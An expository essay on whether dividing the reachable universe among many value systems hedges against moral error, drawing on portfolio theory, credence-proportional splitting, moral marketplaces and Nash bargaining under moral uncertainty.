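# Dividing the long-term future among many value systems as a hedge against moral error

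## What it would mean to divide the future among value systems

Dividing the long-term future among value systems is a proposed safeguard against moral error. If human civilisation, or the machines it builds, spreads beyond the solar system, somebody will decide what to do with the matter and energy of billions of galaxies. If a single moral outlook governed all of it, any serious mistake in that outlook would recur everywhere. Giving many outlooks a share each would limit the damage from one outlook's mistake to its own share, much as investors limit their losses by spreading their savings over many companies.

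In this discussion, a value system is a view of what is good together with the people or agents who would use resources to pursue it. Its share is the fraction of all reachable cosmic resources that it controls. A future is single-view if one value system controls all or nearly all of these resources, and divided if many value systems each control a share.

A moral mistake is a mistake relative to some standard, which writers on the subject usually call the correct moval view. Using this phrase doesn't require believing in objective moral facts. *Better Futures*, by the philosopher William MacAskill (2025), suggests that an anti-realist can take it to mean the preferences she would have after some ideal process of reflection. Someone who thinks there are no moral facts can therefore still fear that the future will be shaped by values she would reject on reflection.

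### What there is to divide

Light leaving Earth today can only ever reach a limited region, because the space between distant galaxies is expanding faster and faster. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls this region the affectable universe. It is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, and by Ord's estimate it contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. MacAskill and Assadi, in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), work with roughly 10²² accessible star systems, a one followed by 22 zeros. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the arrival of very capable AI could shape the future.)

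These are upper limits. Spacecraft that reached only a tenth of the speed of light would cover a tenth of the distance and so reach a thousandth of the matter. Much of that matter may also be unusable. Ord points out that dark matter and thin intergalactic plasma make up 98% of the total, and nobody knows how to exploit either. Still, a thousandth of 20 billion galaxies is 20 million galaxies. On any of these figures, whoever controls the resources outside the solar system controls almost everything civilisation could use.

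The affectable universe loses only about one part in five billion of its volume each year, so a civilisation that waited 50 million years before setting out would lose about 1% of it. Ord concludes that a long delay would be worthwhile if it even slightly improved what civilisation did with each galaxy.

The reasons to expect an early allocation are technological and political. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once AI systems can do the work of human researchers, the effective research workforce could grow very fast. They think this makes a century's worth of technological progress within a decade more likely than not, unless governments or companies agree to slow down. That progress might include space settlement. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output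 would probably be enough to send small craft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. Each craft would carry an AI system and tiny robots that could build an industrial base on arrival.

A country or company with a brief technological lead could claim a great deal before anyone had agreed on rules. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill calls it reasonably likely that the working rule will be "seizers keepers", and he expects perhaps a few years between leaders realizing that settlement is near and settlement beginning. Current law is too unsettled to prevent this. A delegate at the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 64th session*, restated the principle that no nation may appropriate outer space by claim of sovereignty, use or occupation, but it remains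 unclear which private uses would violate the Outer Space Treaty. At the subcommittee's *65th session*, a working group was still drafting initial principles for space resource activities, and scheduled the first of up to six further meetings for 24 September 2026.

Early claims matter more if later generations cannot undo them, and the main reason to think they cannot is that star systems may be much easier to defend than to conquer. An attacker would have to cross enormous distances and hit specific targets from light years away, while the defender could put up protective dust clouds or credibly threaten to destroy whatever the attacker came for. If defenders still have this advantage once technology has stopped advancing, even a weak group could hold its territory against a strong one indefinitely. Some star systems might change hands through trade or gifts, but the final holdings would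 still depend heavily on the first ones. The holders might also be digital minds, which do not age and can copy themselves exactly, so they might never die or change their views.

It is unclear how reliable the defender's advantage would be. Nobody has fought a war between stars, and MacAskill and Assadi call the advantage only plausible. On Earth, such advantages have come and gone, as they did with castles and trenches. If attack proved easier than defense, the strong could absorb the weak, and a divided future could collapse into one with a single view. But an early allocation can deserve attention now even if it is not certain to last. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the present spread in how good the future could be, and that most of this reduction will come from things other than human extinction or AI takeover.

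### Two kinds of future

The most obvious way for a single moral view to control the future is through a dictator. MacAskill describes a more durable version, in which a constitution could outlast everyone who wrote it. A dominant power trains an AI system to enforce the constitution, stores copies of the system in many places, and periodically reloads the original to check that later versions have not drifted from its goals.

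The definition doesn't require oppression, though. A regime that could design its citizens' preferences would have no dissent to suppress. A free and democratic world could also reach sincere agreement through debate, apply the agreed view to every galaxy, and be wrong. The number of people in charge can also differ from the number of value systems. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses "powerholder" for anyone who helps to shape the future, and warns that a small group that seizes power together is likely to be close-knit and similar in background. Ten officials from one administration, for example, may well share one value system.

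In a divided future, one group might fill its galaxies with societies of recognisable human beings, while another runs immense numbers of digital minds and a third leaves its galaxies untouched because it values pristine space. Each group may see the others' choices as a colossal waste, but if any of the three is right, some of the cosmos goes well.

*Beyond Existential Risk* contains the most explicit argument that the future could take this form. MacAskill and Assadi argue against a claim they call Dichotomy, which holds that the future will almost certainly be either close to worthless or close to some very high value. People who believe this have a reason to care only about avoiding catastrophe, since there is no middle ground in which to make improvements. One defence of Dichotomy is that the best use of resources is vastly better than nearly any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi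 call that best use "valorium", without specifying what it is. According to this defence, the future is superb if a civilisation makes valorium and worth almost nothing by comparison if it makes anything else.

Their reply is that a civilisation need not do one or the other. Groups with different values might split space into territories, in rough proportion to the power each has when settlement begins, and only some of those groups would make valorium. The reply is easy to put in symbols. Let *s* be the share held by those who make valorium, and let *e* be the value everyone else gets from a unit of resources, as a fraction of what valorium yields. As a fraction of the best possible future, the value achieved is

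V = s + (1 − s) × e.

If the others are a thousand times less efficient, *e* is 0.001. A 30% share for the valorium-makers then gives a future worth about 30% of the best possible. Depending on their share, the future can have any value from 0.1% to 100% of the best possible, even if the best use of resources is a thousand times better than the rest. The same applies to individuals, who might spend part of their holdings on themselves and part on what they believe is good.

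This formula assumes that value is linear, meaning that doubling the resources doubles the value. If returns diminish, so that each unit of resources adds less value than the one before, a modest share in the right hands might achieve most of the possible value. The formula also assumes that the other groups do little good but no harm. MacAskill and Assadi point out that if some of them produce things that are bad, the total value could be negative.

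I̶t is worth being clear about how far the argument goes.

MacAskill and Assadi use the valorium example to show that in-between futures are possible, and that slightly raising the representation of better moral views at the time of settlement would slightly improve what follows. They do not use it to show that division is desirable. A split that leaves the valorium-makers 30% is far worse than one where they hold everything, and far better than one where they hold nothing, so its value as a change depends on what would otherwise have happened. An investor chooses the weights in a portfolio, but the shares in this kind of division follow power, which is a poor guide to who is right. Power might not even stay spread out. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that rapid progress in AI would concentrate it, because a small lead could quickly become decisive.

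### Moral uncertainty, expected value and variance

The case for hedging against moral error starts from moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what is good or right. This uncertainty can remain even when all the ordinary facts are known. A credence in a moral view is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that the view is correct.

A woman has ten free afternoons a month, which she could spend at a hospice or at an animal rescue centre. She has a credence of 0.5 in each of two simplified moral views. On the first, only afternoons spent with people do any good, and on the second, only afternoons spent with animals do. If she gives all ten afternoons to the hospice, she does either ten afternoons' worth of good or none. The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability, which here is her credence in the view that yields that result. The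 expected value of giving every afternoon to the hospice is therefore 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

If she splits her time evenly instead, she does five afternoons' worth of good whichever view is correct. The expected value is still 5, but she is now certain of a middling result and has no chance of the best one. When she spends all her time on the hospice, each possible result lies 5 away from the mean, so the variance (the average squared distance of the results from their mean) is 25. With the even split, the variance is zero.

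The sums assume that a well-spent afternoon counts for the same amount on both views. Philosophers have proposed several ways to compare value across moral theories, but MacAskill and Assadi report no consensus on which is correct, or even on whether such comparisons are meaningful.

Her case also differs from the cosmic one because she is unsure and divides her own time, whereas each group in a divided future might be certain of its own view and never hedge. The uncertain person is whoever judges the arrangement in advance, without knowing which group is right. To that person, a divided future can look like the kind of hedge that *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* describes, a portfolio that looks good in expectation on more of the views one finds plausible, even though each part of it is bad according to some view.

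### Fairness and protection against error

People may want a divided future for either of two reasons, which are easily confused. One is fairness to those who hold the views. It seems wrong for a handful of people to take the whole cosmos, particularly through a coup, even if they went on to use it superbly. Fairness also raises hard questions. MacAskill asks in *How to Make the Future Better* whether everyone should get an equal part and, if so, how to treat future generations, digital people, or those who have no interest in owning a distant star.

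The other reason to divide the future is protection against error, which would apply even if nobody had a claim to any of it. The two reasons can lead to quite different divisions. If 95% of people held one view, an equal split by headcount would give that view 95% of the galaxies, which may be fair to them but leaves the future badly exposed if they are mistaken. A view with two adherents and a real chance of being correct has a weak claim to a large share on grounds of fairness, but a much stronger one as insurance. The subject here is protection against error, so the unfairness of concentrated power, though serious, gets less attention.

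*The value of moral diversity* contains material for three positions on whether division protects against moral error. The first is that it does, because when many value systems hold shares, one moral mistake is less likely to spoil everything and somebody is more likely to be pursuing the correct view. A sceptic can accept that outcomes would vary less but deny that this is worth anything in itself, because if value is linear, a narrow spread of outcomes is no better than a wide one with the same average. The third position is that division adds to the danger, because each further value system is another chance that somebody will be both willing and able to destroy what all the others hold.

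## The case for spreading resources across many views

The argument that division protects against moral error uses mathematics from finance, which applies to value systems with little change. By this mathematics, the protection sometimes requires no sacrifice of expected value and sometimes requires a large one. Some philosophers have also argued, for reasons largely unrelated to variance, that a morally uncertain person should split her resources among the views she takes seriously.

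### Why investors spread their money

An investor who cares only about expected return should put everything into the company with the highest expected return. If several companies tie, any mixture of them is as good as any one alone, so she never has a reason to prefer a spread. The economist Markowitz (1952) rejected this rule in *Portfolio Selection* because diversification is "both observed and sensible". He proposed that investors treat high expected return as desirable and high variance as undesirable.

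An investor has £100 and a choice of two companies. Each is equally likely to double the money she puts in or lose it all, and their results are independent. If she puts everything into one company, her mean result is £100, but half the time she ends with nothing. If she puts £50 into each, the mean is still £100, but she loses everything only when both companies fail, which happens one time in four. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) falls from £100 to about £71.

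This happens because means and variances combine differently. The mean of a mixture is the weighted average of the means. If she puts a fraction *x* of her money into one company and the rest into the other, the variance of the mixture is

Var = x²V₁ + (1 − x)²V₂ + 2x(1 − x)C.

V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two companies, and C is their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together. C is zero when the companies' results are unrelated. An even split multiplies each variance by a half squared, or a quarter, so the total is half of what she started with.

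Mixing two equally risky holdings lowers the variance unless they are perfectly correlated, in which case the variance stays the same. But Markowitz did not think investors could eliminate risk, since real companies tend to do badly at the same time. In a later interview with the Swiss bank UBS, he said that diversifying risk away works for uncorrelated risks. Whether value systems err together is a large question that the models below leave out for now.

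Markowitz called the portfolios worth considering "efficient", meaning that no other portfolio has the same mean return with less variance, or the same variance with a higher mean return. There are usually many of these, ranging from low risk and low return to high risk and high return, and he left the investor to choose among them.

### When every value system has the same chance of being good

Suppose *n* value systems hold equal shares of the cosmos, and each has the same chance *p* of turning out good, independently of the others. A good value system achieves all the value its share could yield, and a bad one achieves none. The value of the future, as a fraction of the best possible, is then the proportion of value systems that turn out good.

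If there is only one, the future is worth 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, which gives a mean of *p* and a variance of p(1 − p). If there are *n*, each contributes only 1/n of the total, which divides its variance by n². Adding up *n* such contributions gives

mean = p and variance = p(1 − p)/n.

The mean does not depend on the number of value systems. With *p* at 0.1, the mean stays at 0.1, while the standard deviation falls from 0.3 with one value system to 0.03 with a hundred.

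With a single value system, the future has a 90% chance of being worthless and a 10% chance of being perfect. With a hundred, there is about a 94% chance that between 5 and 15 of them turn out good, and a less than 3 in 100,000 chance that none does. A perfect future becomes practically impossible, since all hundred would have to be good. But the expected value stays the same, because the lost chance of a perfect future exactly balances the lost chance of a worthless one.

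The first few value systems provide most of the protection. Four halve the standard deviation, and halving it again takes sixteen. Unequal shares weaken the effect, though, and shares based on power are unlikely to be equal. When shares are unequal, the sum of the squared shares replaces 1/n in the formula for the variance. If one value system held half the cosmos and fifty others held 1% each, the future would be about as variable as if four value systems held equal shares. The number of value systems can therefore be a misleading measure of how well hedged a future is.

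Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* reaches a similar result with a model in which powerholders buy space resources at auction. Most of them care only about the Milky Way and its neighbourhood, so distant galaxies are cheap. Two rare kinds of buyer want those galaxies: "bodhisattvas", who are strongly motivated to pursue the correct values, and "rivals", who want the same resources for something incompatible. The value of the future is the bodhisattvas' share of what these two groups buy. If each kind makes up one in 10,000 people, the expected value is one half once there are enough powerholders that some of these buyers are likely to take part. Adding more powerholders brings the outcome closer to one half without changing the expected value.

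In the simple model, spreading resources doesn't lower the expected value, because every value system has the same chance of being good. If one had a chance of 0.2 and the other 99 each had a chance of 0.1, someone who knew which one was more likely to be good could nearly double the expected value by giving that one all the resources. Spreading them would then mean accepting a lower expected value in exchange for lower variance.

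### When only one view is correct

Many people think that at most one side of a moral disagreement can be right. If filling galaxies with digital minds is the best thing anyone could do, then leaving those galaxies untouched is not. A simple model of this kind of disagreement has three views, exactly one of which is correct. The value of the future is the share of resources that adherents of the correct view control. An observer has credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the three views.

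Giving everything to the likeliest view has an expected value of 0.5 and a 50% chance of achieving nothing. If the shares match the credences instead, the expected value is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.38.

The variance is then only 0.0156, and the future is worth 0.2 even if the least likely view is correct. Equal shares yield exactly one third whichever view is correct. No spread of independent investments could offer that certainty. It is possible here because the outcomes are linked, since if two of the views are wrong, the third must be right.

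In this case, dividing resources in proportion to credences lowers expected value by 0.12, about a quarter of what giving everything to the most likely view would offer, and dividing them equally lowers it by a third. The woman who divided her afternoons between a hospice and an animal rescue centre gained certainty without losing expected value, but only because she had equal credences in her two moral views. When one view is more credible than the others, every unit of resources that goes to another view lowers expected value.

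An observer who dislikes variance might still accept a lower expected value to reduce it, but this gives her no reason to choose shares that match her credences. Shares of 48.5%, 34.5% and 17% have the same expected value as the proportional split, 0.38, with a slightly lower variance of 0.0147, so the proportional split is not quite efficient in Markowitz's sense. Matching shares to credences exactly would need a different justification.

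The hedge's expected value is 0.12 lower than that of a future in which the most credible view gets everything, but it is hard to see who would arrange such a future. A more realistic alternative may be a struggle in which one side ends up with the whole cosmos. If the three groups would win with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and winning is unrelated to being right, the observer's expected value for the struggle is 0.38. That is the same as if the groups had agreed to divide the cosmos in those proportions without fighting.

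| Arrangement | Expected value | Variance | Chance of achieving nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the likeliest view | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Winner takes all, with odds of 50%, 30% and 20% | 0.38 | 0.2356 | 62% |
| Shares of 50%, 30% and 20% | 0.38 | 0.0156 | 0% |
| Equal shares | 0.33 | 0 | 0% |

The match between the two middle rows doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Whatever the odds of winning, a division with shares equal to those odds has the same expected value as the contest and a much lower variance. This is probably the best version of the case for hedging, because nobody has to give up expected value and power doesn't have to go to the most credible view. But it assumes that the winner is no more likely than chance to be right. A contest decided by open debate would have the higher expected value if debate favoured the truth, whereas the division would have the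 higher expected value if ruthlessness decided the contest and ruthless people tended to have worse values.

### Splitting in proportion to credence

The philosophers who have defended splitting at length write about charitable donations. In the work described below, they assume a donor who owns the money and can divide it as she likes, and they do not try to decide who should control distant galaxies.

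Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, think that a person with x% credence in a moral theory should use x% of her resources in the way the theory recommends. They call this principle Proportionality. Their main example is Jane, who intends to give away her fortune but cannot decide between two moral theories. On one theory she should fund deworming pills for children far away, and on the other she should support local soup kitchens. They think she should split the money according to her credence in each theory. They also cite the philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who promised to give away billions of dollars, apparently in accordance with Proportionality.

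The main rival is maximising expected choiceworthiness, which means choosing the option with the highest moral value averaged over moral views, each weighted by credence. Kaczmarek and colleagues work out what it would imply for Jane if she had 60% credence in the deworming theory and 40% in the soup-kitchen theory, and if each theory counted a dollar to its own cause as five times as valuable as a dollar to the other. If *d* is the percentage of her fortune that goes to deworming, the expected choiceworthiness is

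0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d.

Every extra dollar for deworming raises the total, so Jane should give all her money to it. That yields 340, while a 60–40 split yields 308. Splitting lowers the expected value for her, as it does for the observer with three unequal credences.

Kaczmarek and colleagues count this against maximising, and they reason as Markowitz did. Both start from the conviction that spreading is sensible, notice that a popular rule never recommends it except by coincidence, and conclude that something is wrong with the rule. The argument can be no stronger than that conviction, which Kaczmarek and colleagues admit may be far from universal.

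There is some reason to distrust the conviction that donations should be split. In a footnote to his working paper *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd notes that investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their money into bonds, while similar investors offered one bond fund and four stock funds often do the reverse. Both groups are spreading their money evenly across the funds on offer, which looks like a mistake. The urge to split donations may be the same habit. Lloyd replies that his intuition about donations survives reflection much better than any similar intuition about investments, and that moral uncertainty differs from ordinary uncertainty in important ways. The first reply is unlikely to persuade anyone whose intuition about donations doesn't survive reflection.

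Still, the savers' mistake is a better objection to equal shares than to proportional ones. Someone who divides the cosmos equally among three views gives her favourite a third. If she then counts two slightly different versions of the favourite as separate views, they get half between them. Under Proportionality, the two versions split the favourite's credence, so their combined share stays the same.

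Kaczmarek and colleagues also object that maximising requires a common scale for moral value. Some theories sort acts only into permitted and forbidden, while others only rank outcomes as better or worse, and it is hard to see how to convert one into the other. Without a common scale, nobody can say that Jane loses 32 units of value by splitting, but nobody can say that splitting lowers the variance of moral value either, since the variance also compares results across theories. Those who press this objection therefore have to defend splitting on other grounds, and they do so by treating it as a fair compromise between the theories. MacAskill, who defends maximising, has also compared moral uncertainty to the problem of finding the best compromise among people with competing preferences.

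Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that splitting is attractive in Jane's case because soup kitchens neither help nor hinder deworming, and because on both theories the decision matters a great deal compared with her other choices. Space settlement, which also offers plenty of resources to divide, might share these features, provided that what happens in one galaxy doesn't affect the others.

Other choices can't be split. Deciding whether to let anyone leave the solar system before a long period of reflection may be one of these, because a few early departures could settle the matter for everyone. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a runaway trolley will kill two people unless a bystander pushes a man called George into its path, and the bystander has 10% credence in a theory on which she should push him. They consider a lottery in which each theory's chance of winning equals her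 credence in it, so George would have a 10% chance of dying. One of the three finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". As an alternative, they suggest taking whichever option the lottery would be most likely to select, which would spare George.

A donor who is certain of her moral theory may still give to several causes, because the first million dollars for a cause often does more good than the tenth. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, distinguishes this kind of diversifying, within one worldview, from diversifying between worldviews because one is unsure which is right. Only the second kind needs a theory of moral uncertainty. Even a maximiser would match each view's share of resources to her credence in that view if the returns on every view diminished at exactly the right rate. This happens, for example, if on each view only that view's own share has value,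 and the value is logarithmic, so that every doubling of the share adds the same amount.

### Moral views as owners of property

Proportionality determines only the initial division of resources. Lloyd asks us to imagine each moral theory as a person who is certain that the theory is true and who owns a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to the decision-maker's credence in it. These imaginary owners may spend their shares as they please or trade with one another. Lloyd chose this picture because moral uncertainty resembles scarcity. A donor with unlimited money could fund the cause that each theory ranks highest and would not have to choose between them. Societies often deal with scarcity through property and exchange, and under ideal conditions people trade only when both sides gain by their own standards.

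He illustrates the trading with Kathleen, who must decide what work to do and where to donate. She is torn between global health and climate change. Suppose the world mainly needs her research on the climate theory, but mainly needs her donations on the health theory. The two imaginary owners each start with some of her working hours and some of her money. The climate owner uses its money to buy extra hours, so Kathleen does more climate research than she would under a plain split, and all of her donations go to global health. Both owners prefer this to keeping what they had.

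Kaczmarek and colleagues build on the same idea in what they call Moral Marketplace Theory. They use it to handle cases where splitting would be self-defeating. In one of these, Jane gives equal credence to a view on which creating happy people is very good and to a view on which creating anyone is gravely wrong. If half her money goes to a fertility programme and half to contraception, the effects cancel and she might as well have kept it. The imaginary owners would see this coming. Both think that malaria nets are a reasonable use of money, and in the authors' numbers each values the deal at 3 and the stalemate at 0, so they agree to spend everything on nets. (To fix the terms when several deals are possible, the authors use a standard formula from bargaining theory.)

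Groups in a divided future might face similar stalemates on a far larger scale if one wanted to create many more minds and another wanted to prevent this. But some groups may be too weak to get a deal. Plant describes a theory with £1,000 and an opposing theory with £1. The richer side may prefer to spend its £1,000 on its favourite cause and let the other undo £1 worth of it, rather than move all its money to a second choice.

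Starting from ownership also matters when the owners dislike risk. Lloyd contrasts his approach with one that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have discussed, in which failure to agree can lead to a lottery for control of everything. In his example, a theory with a 60% chance of winning is so averse to risk that 36% of the money for certain would be just as good as the gamble. Its representative therefore bargains from a weak position and gets only half the money, despite the theory's 60% credence. The contest for the whole cosmos was a lottery of this kind. If the groups negotiated under the threat of such a contest, the most cautious could get a smaller share than their odds of winning, so the shares might not match the odds as neatly as they do in the table.

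Fixed shares are attractive partly because they limit how much an improbable view can receive. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor who is about to pay for malaria nets when she hears of a charity that claims to save souls from eternal damnation. She has almost no faith in the religion behind it, but on that religion a saved soul is worth astronomically more than a saved life. The charity may get all her money if she maximises expected choiceworthiness, but it gets almost nothing if each view receives a share equal to her credence in it. The same problem could easily arise with space, since filling the cosmos with minds is enormously valuable on some views. In an example from Plant, reducing risks to humanity's survival is hundreds of times more cost-effective, on one theory, than fighting poverty. A maximiser with only 1% credence in that theory would still put all her money into reducing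 those risks, whereas under proportional shares they would get 1%.

Some philosophers will not see this as an advantage, because they accept that a small chance of enormous value should dominate. Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that the dispute is unresolved. Even if they are right, proportional shares are only as sensible as the credences they are based on. Jane can use her own credences, but a divided cosmos would have many owners with different credences, and the case for Proportionality does not settle whose should count.

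### Letting one project offset the harms of another

A project can do harm, not just waste its share of resources, and *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* proposes portfolios of projects to guard against such harm. The post's main example is aid to people in poverty. The aid helps them, but it may lead them to eat more meat and may affect wild animals in ways nobody can predict. A donor who is unsure how much animals matter can't tell whether the aid does more good than harm.

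An example with invented numbers shows how a mixture might help. In this example, each unit of spending on aid does 10 units of good for people but could, at worst, do 2 units of harm to farmed animals and 3 to wild ones. Each unit spent on farm-animal campaigns does 5 units of good for farmed animals but could do 2 units of harm to wild animals. Each unit spent on helping wild animals does them at least 4 units of good. A donor with four units to spend could put one into aid, one into farm-animal campaigns and two into helping wild animals. Even if every possible harm occurs, people gain 10 units, farmed animals gain 3 and wild animals gain 3. The mixture is better than doing nothing for all three groups, while aid alone might harm two of them.

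A commenter on the post objected that if the gains to people and animals can be added together, some single project must already be better than doing nothing, and the donor could fund the best one. With the numbers above, the mixture is worth 16 in the worst case. Spending all four units on aid would be worth 20, because each unit benefits people by 10 and harms animals by at most 5. The reply was that offsetting is meant for people who can't add the gains together, for example because they don't know how to weigh a chicken's suffering against a child's. They can still see that the mixture leaves none of the three groups worse off. Offsetting is much less useful to someone who is confident about the weights.

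Applied to space, this suggests a benefit of division that the two models left out. One group might fill its galaxies with Earth-like worlds, including predators, parasites and starvation. Another might fill its galaxies with animals that live well, which would offset some of that suffering on moral views that allow it. But the donor in the example chooses her four units together, whereas no one would choose the whole mixture in a divided future. *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* asks a similar question about charity: whether individuals or a whole community should aim for a balanced portfolio. It expresses doubt that there is any fundamental reason to decide as a community. In a divided future, each group would pursue its own values and might have no interest in repairing what the others had done. If none of them cared about wild animals, there would be no offsetting, however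 many groups there were.

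## The case that lower variance is worth nothing in itself

Dividing the cosmos among groups in proportion to their odds of winning a contest for it is better than holding the contest only if lower variance is worth something. A risk-neutral person cares only about expected value, which is the same for both, so she is indifferent between them. She may object to the contest because it would kill people or waste resources, but those harms would lower its expected value.

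A risk-neutral person still cares about catastrophe. In the earlier example, the contest's 62% chance of achieving nothing already lowers its expected value. On this view, marking the contest down again for its variance counts the same bad outcomes twice.

### Why one view gets everything

Suppose an observer has credence *p* in one moral view and 1 − *p* in another. A unit of resources used as the first view recommends is worth *a* if that view is correct and nothing otherwise. A unit used as the second view recommends is worth *b* if the second view is correct. If adherents of the first view control a fraction *x* of all resources, the expected value is

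EV = p × a × x + (1 − p) × b × (1 − x).

Plotted against *x*, this is a straight line, so its highest point is always at one end. If *a* equals *b*, the more credible view should get everything, as deworming did in Jane's case. But with *p* at 0.6, *a* at 1 and *b* at 2, the line falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and the less credible view should get everything because the stakes are higher on that view. The line is level only if p × a equals (1 − p) × b, and then every division is equally good.

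In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend maximising expected choiceworthiness by comparing moral uncertainty with other kinds. People are uncertain about biology, history and mathematics, and nobody thinks that each subject needs its own rule for making decisions. Someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth decimal digit of π should be willing to pay ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7, even though the digit could not have been different. They see no reason to treat moral questions differently. They also describe Sophie, who is sure that she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person, and it would be strange if she had to find out which before she could decide what to eat.

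The philosopher Zanetti, in an article for the London School of Economics, is unconvinced by the comparison between moral uncertainty and ordinary gambles. Someone torn between moral theories must know roughly what those theories recommend, so she should usually be able to tell how much of her uncertainty is moral. Risk analysts also treat some kinds of uncertainty differently from others. Defenders of the comparison accept that it supports risk neutrality about morality only if risk neutrality is right for ordinary gambles.

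### Splitting the pot

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2019) tests the risk-neutral rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness, on a case called "Splitting the pot". James has a fixed charity budget to spend on fighting poverty or on animal welfare, and he knows exactly what his money would achieve in each case. But he is torn between a theory on which animal suffering counts for little, so that poverty is an enormously better cause, and a theory on which the opposite is true. Many people in his position feel a powerful pull towards splitting the money, which the rule can't explain if value is linear.

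Bargaining theory can. The mathematician John Nash proposed a formula for the deal that rational bargainers would reach, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply it to moral theories as if each were a bargainer. For each theory, they take the gain from an option over what would happen if the bargaining failed, known as the disagreement point. They raise each gain to the power of the credence in that theory and multiply the results. With two theories, the best option is the one with the highest value of

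N = (u₁ − d₁)^p × (u₂ − d₂)^(1 − p),

where *u* is the value of the option on each theory and *d* is the value of the disagreement point. The option that maximises a product also maximises its logarithm, which here is

log N = p × log(u₁ − d₁) + (1 − p) × log(u₂ − d₂).

Nash bargaining therefore maximises the average of the logarithms of the gains, weighted by credence. Raising a theory's gain from 1% to 2% of the maximum increases the logarithm as much as raising it from 50% to 100%, so leaving any theory with almost nothing greatly lowers the average.

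Moral theories don't negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if negotiations failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several disagreement points, including doing nothing and the worst available result for each theory. Suppose James uses the worst results and has credence *p* in the first theory. If he gives a fraction *x* of the money to poverty, the gains are *x* on the first theory and 1 − *x* on the second, and the option's score is *x*^*p*(1 − *x*)^(1 − *p*). The logarithm of this score is highest where *p*/*x* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *x*), which means that *x* equals *p*. With 60% credence in the first theory, he gives 60% of the money to poverty, even though value is linear on both theories. He doesn't need a common scale for the two theories, because multiplying all of one theory's values by ten multiplies every option's score by the same factor.

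Nash bargaining values a gamble on each theory at its expected value on that theory. If James tosses a weighted coin to give the whole pot to poverty with 60% probability and to animals with 40%, the expected gains are 0.6 on the first theory and 0.4 on the second. A 60–40 split yields the same gains, so Nash bargaining ranks the toss and the split equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the pot would be just as happy to toss a coin for it. They conclude that either returns diminish in the cases that make splitting attractive, or splitting isn't better after all.

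With credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in three views, dividing the cosmos in those proportions has a Nash score of about 0.357. A winner-takes-all contest with the same odds has the same score, even though the division guarantees the correct view at least a fifth of everything and the contest will probably leave it with nothing.

Another of their examples shows the reverse, with two options that have the same spread of final outcomes but different scores. James has equal credence in two theories. The first option is worth 2 on one theory and 1 on the other, and a fair coin determines which is which. The second option is always worth 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second. With either option, the outcome is equally likely to be worth 2 or 1 on the correct theory. But the first option scores 1.5 and the second only about 1.41, because the coin gives the first option the same expected value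 on both theories.

Nash bargaining is therefore averse to inequality between the theories' expectations. A hedge against the cosmos actually turning out worthless requires an aversion to risk in final outcomes, which Nash bargaining doesn't provide.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the defence that if thousands of donors each tossed a weighted coin, the total donations would almost certainly come close to a proportional split. They reply that this uses a theory of moral uncertainty to solve a problem of coordination among donors. The defence fails for a simpler reason in the case of the cosmos, because there would be only one toss.

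The marketplace theory of Kaczmarek and colleagues doesn't recommend the toss to James, because each imaginary owner starts with a share of the money and can spend it. But these owners also value gambles at their expected value. An owner with 60% of the money would consider herself no worse off if she swapped it for a 60% chance of all of it. The theory therefore makes the split the starting point without showing that it is any safer than the gamble.

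### Independence and small worlds

Favouring coin tosses also violates Independence, a standard axiom of decision theory. Suppose someone likes option L at least as much as option M. Independence requires her to like a gamble between L and some third option N at least as much as a gamble between M and N with the same odds. Both gambles give the same chance of N, so that chance shouldn't affect how she compares them.

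If James has equal credences, giving everything to poverty and giving everything to animals both have a Nash score of zero, so he is indifferent between them. By Independence, he should then be indifferent between giving everything to poverty and tossing a fair coin between the causes. But the toss scores 0.5, so under the Nash theory he should prefer it. If the coin selects poverty and he applies the theory again before handing over the money, he should toss again, and he could go on like this forever.

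Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count the violation as an objection in itself, because any real alternative to maximising expected choiceworthiness must break at least one of the standard axioms. They are more troubled by what they call the problem of small worlds. Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate $1 million to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory, on which the donation matters far more than the killing, and a common-sense theory, on which the killing matters far more. Nash bargaining recommends a coin toss for each decision if she treats them separately, but if she considers them together, it recommends letting the two die and donating to reduce extinction risk, which is nearly ideal on both theories.

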